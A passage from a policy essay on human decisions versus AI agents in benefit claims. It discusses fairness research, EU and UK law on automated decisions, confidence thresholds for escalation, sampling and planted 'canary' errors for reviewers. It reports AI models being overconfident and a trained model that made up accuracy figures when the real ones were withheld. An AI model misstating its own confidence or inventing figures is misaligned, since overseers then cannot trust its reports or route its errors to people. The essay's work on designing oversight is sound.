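But these are reasons for the policy, so they could explain to the claimant why there is an income limit, but not why the agents counted her sister's loan towards it. An agent could write her an explanation of that too, but it would be composing it for the occasion, so Huq's safeguard against reasons invented afterwards would no longer apply.

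Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as fishing licence applications, as long as people can promptly appeal to a human. He thinks such decisions are relatively rare. When an Australian minister has too many cases to consider personally, Pasquale proposes appointing more ministers or having parliament share out the duty. On that approach, the housing agency would need many more referees. Even at Nevada's five minutes a ruling, 5,000 claims would take about 417 hours of reviewer time for every hour the agency has, and at three hours each they would take 15,000.

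### Do people find human decisions fairer?

In most experiments, people rate a procedure as fairer when a human makes the decision. For *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 Americans read about a man called John Smith who, depending on the version, was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

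A hearing and reasoning that people could follow each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points. Each helped the algorithm about as much as the human, even though John's hearing before the algorithm consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered both was rated about as highly as a human who offered neither. When the procedures were the same, the human was still rated higher.

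Participants' beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and their beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Their beliefs about whether John had been able to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. This suggests that the gap could shrink as people come to trust machines' accuracy, although the percentages depend on statistical assumptions that the researchers could not verify.

A later experiment found that people care about procedure for more than its effect on accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems. Involving a human in the decision raised the probability of choosing a system by 27 percentage points. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% of qualified applicants to 10% raised it by about the same amount. The option of human review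 after a rejection raised it by 16 points, and an independent bias audit raised it by 7.

The job seekers did not find appeals more attractive as mistakes became more common, though they should have if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. Some may have doubted that an appeal would help, because they had no information on how well appeals worked. But Wang and colleagues set the error rates themselves instead of asking people what they believed about accuracy, so their study is the better test of this question. Its result counts against the idea that people want only a more accurate machine. It also suggests that a system-wide audit, which Huq prefers to individual review, would satisfy people less.

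Other researchers have studied arrangements in which a person reviews a machine's recommendation. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) used stories about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants considered full automation the least fair, but rated a process with little human involvement as highly as one run entirely by humans. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that 264 participants viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

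*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 7,651 participants, on how much review people expect. According to NJB's summary of the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one. Even minimal scrutiny closed the fairness gap overall, though only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad algorithm look legitimate.

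Human review does not improve ratings in every study. Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people about a city that used AI to look for illegal holiday rentals. Participants saw a human working with AI as more able and benevolent than AI alone, but the researchers cite two earlier studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which the ability to contest a decision made it seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

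Good explanations can also narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, presented 4,250 people in Germany with decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university place. Explanations that addressed the applicant's own case improved fairness ratings more than a statement of the general rule did. They improved ratings of automated decisions most, and in some cases closed the gap.

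Almost all of this evidence comes from people imagining a situation, often someone else's, though it still matters politically. *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (Shany, 2023) lists broad political support, moral claims and an analysis of the problem among the things advocates of new human rights have relied on in the past. But if a reviewer who barely looks at a case is enough to satisfy the public, public approval cannot show that a right to a human decision protects anyone. An agency could honour the right on paper, win people's trust and go on making the same mistakes.

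### Review for those who ask

At high volume, a right to a human decision in every case defeats most of its own purposes. With less than a second for each claim, the housing agency's reviewer could not listen to anyone, notice that a transfer was a loan or form her own reasons. Her signature would wrongly suggest that she had done so. She could reject the agents' decisions at random, but this would not make them more accurate.

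One argument for the right holds despite these numbers, because it depends on people being slow. An agency that needs an official's decision before it recovers money from anyone will pursue fewer people. Huq replies that the value of this friction depends on what the state is doing. It may protect claimants from hasty demands for repayment, but it would also keep eligible families waiting for rent money. The agency could therefore require a human decision before it takes money back and still let its AI agents approve payments.

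In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) examines several purposes of the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them. He argues that the law should stop protecting human decisions as such and support human agency in other ways, with people involved before, after and above the loop. At the housing agency, claimants might help to draft the policy, contest their own refusals and elect legislators who examine the overall results.

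Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban had already made a detailed case for one of these mechanisms in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They argue that people should be able to challenge an AI decision through a procedure modelled on due process, in addition to the audits and design rules for the system as a whole. This right might set exact steps and deadlines or only a general standard of fairness, and it might guarantee just a procedure or also give people substantive grounds on which to win. It requires someone, or something, with the authority to change the decision, but a human doesn't have to make the original one.

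Suppose the agents refuse 1,000 of every 5,000 claims, and 5% of the refused claimants ask for a human review. Fifty reviews of ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours. The agency has only one hour available, so it would still have to hire people. Spending ten minutes on every claim, however, would take 833 hours. Ten minutes is enough for a phone call to the sister and a written answer from a named official. The reviewer would need the power to depart from the rule as well as to check the arithmetic, because otherwise the claimant would get a hearing with no chance of equity.

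Huq's worry about who appeals applies fully here. People who are ill, frightened of officials or unsure of the language may never ask, and they may include many of those a refusal harms most. The agency can reduce the problem by letting claimants ask in one step and having reviewers check a random sample of uncontested refusals. It can also give specific reasons in its letters. A claimant who reads only that her income is too high may assume that the agents found something she forgot, but if the letter says they counted $600 from her sister, she knows what to dispute.

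## Where the law requires a human

Laws already address when a human must be involved in a decision, though philosophers have not settled whether a claimant deserves a human decision. Some laws require an official to take part before a decision takes effect. Others let a machine decide as long as a person reviews the decision when someone objects, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for complaints about content moderation. A newer approach regulates how people design and supervise the system, without requiring anyone to review a particular claim. The housing agency could comply with some of these laws but not others.

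### The EU's rule on purely automated decisions

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the requirement for human involvement to a French law of 1978, which stopped courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, now covers any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for a person or affects them about as seriously. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 covers the housing agency's refusals. The article describes a right, but the EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, so it protects a claimant even if she has never heard of it.

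The word "solely" does not let the agency avoid the rule by having someone sign each refusal. Guidelines the authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token, and a reviewer with 0.72 seconds for each claim could give it only a token review.

The three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. The agency has no contract with its claimants, and claimants who can't pay their rent are hardly free to refuse consent. The agency would therefore need a law that authorises automated decisions and contains suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists the right to obtain human intervention among these safeguards, along with the rights to express a view and to challenge the decision.

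Germany has such a law for social benefits. Section 31a of the tenth book of its Social Code lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider any relevant facts from the claimant that the automated procedure would miss. This could do more than a signature would to help the claimant whose sister lent her the rent, because the agency would have to consider her explanation.

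### When a score counts as the decision

Organisations often split a decision between a machine that produces a score and a person who acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision.

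In December 2023 the Court ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the company that calculated it would have no duty to explain it.

Suppose the housing agency bought fraud scores from a contractor, and its caseworkers refused nearly everyone who scored above 80. By the Court's reasoning, the contractor would be making automated decisions even though a caseworker signed every refusal.

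The Court did not say how much reliance is too much, and a high rate of agreement does not show how much caseworkers rely on the recommendations. Caseworkers who follow 99% of them may have stopped reading the files, or they may have read them carefully and found few mistakes. The agency could find out by slipping in files with known errors and measuring how many the caseworkers catch.

A second case concerned what the person is entitled to know. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22). In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that wants to protect a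 trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court followed this ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

The explanation the Court suggested resembles the test for tracking, since both concern how a system would behave if the facts were different. The housing agency could tell the claimant that it would have paid her if it had not counted $600 from her sister. To know this is true, the agency would have to rerun her claim without the transfers, not just have an agent write a plausible explanation.

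### Britain's move from permission to review

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now generally automate significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. The usual protection is now review after the decision. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the result.

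Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. These limits would often affect the housing agency, because many claimants report a disability. To automate decisions that use this information, the agency would need either each claimant's explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful. A future government could therefore declare that checking a sample of decisions is enough.

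The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an official held refusal letters overnight and could stop any of them, the decisions would not count as entirely automated, even if the official read none of the letters.

### Whether rules and spot checks count

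The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has addressed this question in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which it updated on 31 March. According to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, the consultation was due to close on 29 May, with final guidance to follow.

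Under the draft, a reviewer should understand the system, consider the data behind the decision and have the authority to change it. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect, and for every person the organisation decides about. Designing or building the system does not count as review, because designers finish long before anyone applies and cannot alter a specific outcome. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough either, because they miss some decisions. If the housing agency checked 60 of its 5,000 claims before sending the letters, the other 4,940 decisions would still be solely automated.

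Defenders of policy-level direction lose this argument about definitions, but the ICO has not rejected their broader view. The ICO is deciding who should get extra safeguards, and someone can need them even if the organisation firmly controls its system.

In the draft's one concession to rules, a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and the machine that rejects a card only applies it. The same might be true if the housing agency refused everyone whose declared income was above $2,000 a month. But when its agents read bank statements and conclude that a sister's transfers are income, they are evaluating the claimant. The ICO gives an automated benefits assessment as an example of a solely automated decision, but that assessment relies on profiling, so it is unclear whether an income limit alone would count as one.

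This distinction could give a claimant refused under a crude rule fewer rights than one refused after a detailed assessment, even though crude rules often fit unusual cases worst. An agency could also avoid the safeguards by simplifying its rules. The final guidance would be better if it applied the concession only where nobody could reasonably dispute the facts, such as the type of a payment card.

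Organisations already find the standard hard to apply. In a draft impact assessment for the new guidance, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Supervising the system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risks. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and whether to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

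Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must be able to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system. How much oversight the Act requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

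None of this requires a person to approve every output. For benefits, the Act requires what Baum and Laux would call a switch rather than a gate. The legislators wrote in an approval requirement where they wanted one. For example, at least two people must generally verify a match from a remote biometric identification system separately before anyone acts on it.

The power to reverse any decision is of limited use when nobody sees most decisions. A supervisor at the agency can step in only if a threshold, a complaint or a pattern in the totals draws her attention to a claim. The agency's choice of thresholds and statistics may therefore matter more than the stop button. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of decisions that a person must review, and regulators have not yet decided how much review "effective" oversight requires.

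They may not decide for some time. The rules for benefits and other listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 (Barczentewicz, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would apply from 2 August 2028. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note dated 22 June, put the agreed changes forward for adoption.

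### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The postponement is part of the digital omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU technology law. Another part, which would amend the GDPR, including Article 22, has moved much more slowly.

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's proposal for Article 22. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new version would allow such decisions "only where" one of the three exceptions applied, which sounds more permissive but has much the same logical effect. The more important change would let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so a regulator could no longer object that a bank has loan officers who could do the job.

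The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, has resisted parts of this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. By May the Council was again working on a rewritten article, but with the "right not to be subject" wording restored. Barczentewicz, who prefers the Commission's approach, complains that the clarification about contracts had moved into the preamble, which can influence how courts interpret the law but does not bind them as an article does. The European Data Protection Board, where national regulators coordinate their work, would also set criteria for decisions based on profiling.

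The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, explains that the two institutions cannot start negotiating until Parliament has done so. Barczentewicz described the May draft, and the Council kept revising the package until October, so its agreed wording on Article 22 may differ. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

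The outcome matters more to banks and employers than to a benefits agency. The agency would rely on a law rather than a contract, and the Commission's proposal leaves the exception for decisions authorized by law, including its requirement for safeguards, essentially unchanged.

### What the agency would have to do

In an EU country with no law authorising automated benefit decisions, the agency could not operate as planned. Officials would have to judge the claims themselves. The agents could gather evidence and make recommendations, but the officials would have to be willing to reject them. If the agents refused 1,000 of every 5,000 claims, reviewing only the refusals, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours for every hour of reviewer time the agency has. Approvals also have legal effects, so reviewing only the refusals might not be enough.

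If the legislature passed an authorising law, the agents could decide the claims. The agency would then need officials who could hear objections and change decisions, and would need to be able to explain how its agents had handled a particular claimant's data. From December 2027, the AI Act would also require trained supervisors. The agency would have to meet both sets of requirements, so a supervisor watching the refusal rate could not replace the official who reconsiders a claim.

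A British agency could start sooner, at least with claims that involve no sensitive data. It would have to tell claimants about the automated decisions and offer human review on request, so it would still need to hire some reviewers. Claims that mention a disability would need a firmer legal basis or a person to decide them. Sending all of those to caseworkers could easily overwhelm the agency, giving it a strong reason to ask Parliament for explicit authority to automate them.

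## The case for dividing decisions between people and agents

Where the law lets the housing agency's agents decide claims, it usually still requires officials who can hear objections. Supporters of a mixed system would also have people decide exceptional claims and check a random sample of routine ones. The three kinds of review find different mistakes. Exception thresholds pick out claims that look costly or doubtful, samples can reveal errors in claims that looked ordinary, and claimants who object can supply facts that only they know.

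Utah is trying a version of this with prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, and the system refers complex cases to clinicians. TechTarget reports that in early results the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician.

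### How a claim reaches a person

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or low-confidence. Suppose the housing agency applies this advice to the claimant whose sister lent her the rent. The agents propose to refuse her claim and recover $700 they have already paid.

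Software first checks the amount. The agency sends a caseworker any recovery above $1,000, so $700 does not trigger a review.

The next check is whether the decision can be reversed. A refusal can lead to the claimant losing her flat, so the check has to consider the decision's likely consequences as well as whether the agency can change its own records. If the file contained an eviction notice, the claim would go to a caseworker, but this claimant has not received one.

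The third check, for novelty, is whether the claim resembles the ones the agency used to test its agents. Transfers from relatives were common in the test claims, so this one looks familiar.

Finally, the software compares the agents' confidence with a threshold. If they are 97% confident that the refusal is correct and the threshold is 98%, the claim goes to a caseworker.

Caseworkers may need different help depending on why a case reached them. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians what they would want to see when an AI prescribing system handed them a case. If the evidence supported several treatments, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options. If the system had seen too few similar patients, only 37% wanted that summary, and 47% wanted the clinical data with no recommendation. A housing caseworker with an unfamiliar claim might likewise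 do better without the agents' suggested answer.

The agency also has to decide what happens to claims that no rule covers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that acts unless its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the opposite default, in which software blocks forbidden actions, approves listed low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. The second approach is safer when something unforeseen happens, but it needs a nearly complete list. If the agency's list failed to cover 10% of claims, caseworkers would receive 500 claims for every hour of reviewer time.

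Whichever default the agency chooses, the agents should not be able to skip the checks. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose in *Agent-Native Applications* that limits and human checkpoints be put in the software around the agents, so that these controls don't depend on the agents' self-restraint.

### Choosing the threshold

A confidence threshold looks like a technical setting, but it depends on how bad a mistake is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold that minimises expected cost. Let *c_L* be the cost of the human labour when an agent hands over a case, and *c_W* the cost of a wrong decision. If the agent's confidence is accurate, it should hand over every case in which its confidence is below

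*τ* = 1 − *c_L* / *c_W*.

Suppose a review costs the housing agency $10. The threshold should be 90% if a wrong refusal does $100 of harm, 98% if it does $500, and 99% if it does $1,000. Nobody can look up the harm of wrongly refusing a family help with its rent, so whoever chooses the threshold has to judge it, and that judgment is a policy decision.

An agency can instead set the threshold to fit its staffing. If a 98% threshold sends 300 claims to a reviewer who has time for six, the agency may lower the threshold until only six arrive, perhaps at 60%. By the same formula, a 60% threshold makes sense only if a wrong refusal does $25 of harm. Few legislators would vote for that figure, but they might never learn that the agency had in effect adopted it.

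The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they catch only half of the wrong decisions they see, each review prevents half as much harm, and the best threshold in the $500 example falls from 98% to 96%.

An agency that lets its agents judge when to ask for help has still chosen a threshold, though it may not know what that threshold is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, then had them choose whether to act or hand over the case. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini handed over half its cases when the likely accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Newer models may behave differently, so an agency could change its policy just by updating its software.

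Clinicians disagree about who should make this choice. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, no option won a majority, although 59.5% in total chose some kind of regulator, clinical board or body with several interested parties. Only 5.3% chose AI companies. Most respondents came from one hospital system, so other clinicians might answer differently. For the housing agency, the argument for a public decision is simpler because the threshold determines which families get a human decision, and legislators can debate that as easily as they debate the income limit.

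### Confident mistakes

Suppose the agents are 99% sure that the sister's transfers are income. That is above the 98% threshold, so nobody reviews the claim. The main weakness of routing by confidence is that it misses cases in which the agents are confident but wrong.

Such mistakes are common. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared models' estimates of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy across 304 combinations of model and task condition, and found overconfidence in 66%. Good average calibration can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80% and its actual accuracy 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loan applications and as much as 27 too high on toxic comments. The housing agency's agents could likewise be well calibrated overall but badly overconfident about people with irregular wages.

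Training solves only part of this problem, because an agent that has learned to apply a threshold still needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy. After the researchers trained one model to work out the expected costs, it made the right choice in almost every test, including on a kind of task it had not trained on. In those tests, the researchers told it how accurate its predictions were likely to be. When they withheld that information, the model made up accuracy figures and got about 84% of the choices right.

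Agents that are equally accurate can differ in how well their confidence separates good answers from bad ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records. For each system, they looked for the confidence threshold that would meet a reliability target with the fewest human reviews, then tested it on cases they had kept aside. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time on its own and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. An agency that bought GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would therefore need about a third more reviews to meet that target.

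Utah's early results may also include mistakes that the AI made with confidence. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so they disagreed with about 9%, none of which the AI had escalated. The sample was small, and a disagreement does not prove that the AI was wrong. But if any of these were errors, the escalation rule missed them, and physicians saw them only because the pilot's first phase had them check every renewal.

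### What a random sample can show

Defenders of the mixed system reply that people should also check some decisions at random, however confident the agents are. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a sample of 300, this probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So if reviewers check 300 decisions and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors found, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

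This evidence is useful and takes modest effort to collect. Carefully reviewing the sample at ten minutes per claim would take 50 hours, and the sample doesn't need to be larger for ten million claims than for 100,000.

But this calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the true error rate is probably below about 2%.

Errors that affect only a rare group are harder to catch by sampling. Suppose the agents wrongly refuse every claim from foster carers who receive a particular allowance, and that these carers make 1 in 2,000 claims. The probability that a sample of 300 claims includes none of theirs is (1,999/2,000)^300, or about 86%. Yet in 2,000 hours of reviewer time, roughly one person's working year, the agents would decide ten million claims and wrongly refuse 5,000 foster carers.

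To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of these claims, reviewers would have to check about 6,000 claims in total. A single error in 6,000 would probably look like a fluke, so the reviewers would also have to work out why it happened and search for similar claims.

The agency can do much better if it suspects which groups are affected. If it drew 300 claims from foster carers alone, the pattern would be obvious within minutes. It could also check more refusals than payments, or more claims from people with unusual incomes. But this works only for groups that somebody has thought of. For the others, the agency depends on appeals, which large online platforms already handle in great numbers. A foster carer who knows that her allowance should not count can find this error more easily than a random check can, provided that she appeals and that someone notices when a second foster carer does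 the same.

### Protecting the quality of review

Reviewers need time to do all of this work. Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation set a maximum load for each reviewer that varies with the risk of the cases. The organisation would track how long cases wait, how many each person approves in an hour and how often reviewers overrule the agents. If the load went over the limit, it would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

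*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that when a competent reviewer needs more time than the operation allows, the action should come under limits set in advance for the agents rather than go to an approval queue. The housing agency would then have to admit that policy alone decides certain claims. That would at least be more honest than having an official approve them in 0.72 seconds each, though it could conflict with laws that require a person to be involved.

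The agency could check that reviewers are still reading the files by planting errors in the queue, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries". They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Reid and colleagues would also reuse old cases. Experts would first agree on the right answer with plenty of time, and the organisation would then measure how often reviewers reach it under their normal workload.

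A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Larger tests take time she could have spent on real claims, and the agency must make sure that no planted refusal ever reaches a family.

Planted errors also resemble the mistakes their designers know about, so a reviewer may catch all of them and still miss the foster carers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people start working towards it. Reviewers who expect one planted refusal in every batch may stop looking after they find it. Planted errors are still the best of the proposed checks, because a reviewer's speed and rate of disagreement cannot show whether she was right.

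Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Clyde (2021) complains in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that companies give reviewers responsibility for decisions while executives and engineers keep the power over the system. Reid and colleagues would let reviewers stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw its access to tools, cancel actions that have not yet taken effect and return the work to people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that organisations should practise stopping the system and time how long it takes, to make sure they can stop it before harm occurs.

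At the housing agency, a reviewer who discovers the error about foster carers should be able to halt all refusals of that kind the same afternoon. This will not help families who have already been evicted because of a refusal. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's consequential actions may be impossible to reverse. Holding refusals for a day before sending them would give reviewers time to stop the wrong ones, while payments could go out immediately.

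### Holding volume to what people can review

Reid and colleagues treat slowing the agents as a response to an overloaded queue. A stricter view makes it a condition of running the operation at all. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review is real only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs that need accountable review, *L* the time a proper review of each one takes and *C* the reviewer time available. With 5,000 claims, ten minutes for each and one hour of reviewer time, the housing agency exceeds the limit 833 times over.

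Supporters of the mixed system would answer that most claims don't need individual review, so *V* should count only the exceptions, samples and appeals. Naito applies the limit to fields where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish the right answer, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone can submit work. His examples include patent applications, court filings and academic papers. Housing claims arguably fit too, except those that can be decided by checking a payslip.

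Exceptions that fit within the limit today may soon exceed it. Naito assumes that the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year, while an organisation adds reviewers at a steadier pace. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers without further hiring delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Permanently removing 95% of the workload, as the agency might by leaving 95% of claims to its agents, delays it by 11.4 years. Only slower growth in the workload changes the longer-term outlook.

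He proposes capping the work that reviewers accept. Each submission would count toward the cap based on features that software can measure, so a patent application with fifty claims and 120 pages would use more of it than a ten-page application with three claims. People could submit more after a waiting period tied to their identity. In Naito's simulations, which rest on assumed growth rates, this delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most runs, the advantage disappeared if the effect on workload faded within about six years.

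Clyde raises a problem for any strict limit of this kind, because an organisation with enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own may not need automation. Agents could still shorten each review by gathering the evidence, but that would not cut it from ten minutes to less than a second.

Capping housing applications would also harm the people review is supposed to protect. A family may lose its home while waiting four months for a careful decision, just as it may after a careless refusal. Naito argues that even if AI errs less often than people, the total number of serious failures matters and can rise as volume grows. But leaving an eligible family unpaid is also a serious failure for a benefits agency.

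A cap makes more sense for cases that the agency starts itself, such as demands for repayment and fraud investigations. Nobody is waiting for these, so the agency could limit them to the number its officials can properly examine. It would recover less money, but its agents could not send thousands of mistaken demands before an official had read any of them.

### Making agencies prove that oversight works

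Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green found that the policies assumed people could correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most research suggested that people could not do so reliably. This objection applies to mixed systems as well as to human approval of every decision.

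Green argues that these rules can make matters worse by making flawed systems look respectable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but allowed judges to consider its scores as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because a tool that may not change any sentence serves no purpose, since it can only improve sentences by changing some of them.

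Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies faulted the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose such a system more responsible than the officers who used it. Similarly, the housing director could buy unreliable agents, send 1% of claims to a caseworker and blame the caseworker for what went wrong.

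Green wants agencies to justify a system in two stages before they use it. The agency would first write a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it is accurate and fair. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to run experiments showing that they can do so, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to review and approve the report before the agency could use the system. Green draws on examples such as a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

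An algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion largely on its own, and too much human involvement might make them worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, with help from an algorithm only if research shows that it improves the results.

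For the housing agency, this would probably mean that agents apply the income limit and people decide whether a family "cannot reasonably afford" its rent. Green assumed that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to new circumstances, which is less true of agents that can read a claimant's letter. His demand for evidence does not depend on that assumption, and it would also apply to the mixed system. The agency would have to show that its thresholds identify the claims that need a person and that its reviewers decide those claims better than the agents would.

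### The cost of waiting for proof

Delay can also harm people. Suppose caseworkers get 6% of an agency's 100,000 monthly claims wrong, and the new system would get 3% wrong. Each month spent on approval then means 3,000 more wrong decisions. If the new system would instead get 9% wrong, keeping it out of use prevents 3,000 wrong decisions a month.

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how often such systems turn out to be bad and how long a bad one would run before anyone stopped it. Let *q* be the probability that the system is worse than the caseworkers by the same margin, *m* the length of the review in months and *T* the number of months a bad system would otherwise run. A review that reliably identifies bad systems prevents more errors than it causes when

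*q T* > (1 − *q*) *m*.

If one system in five is bad, a six-month review is worthwhile only if a bad system would otherwise run for more than two years. An agency that could detect and stop a bad system within weeks would have much less reason to wait.

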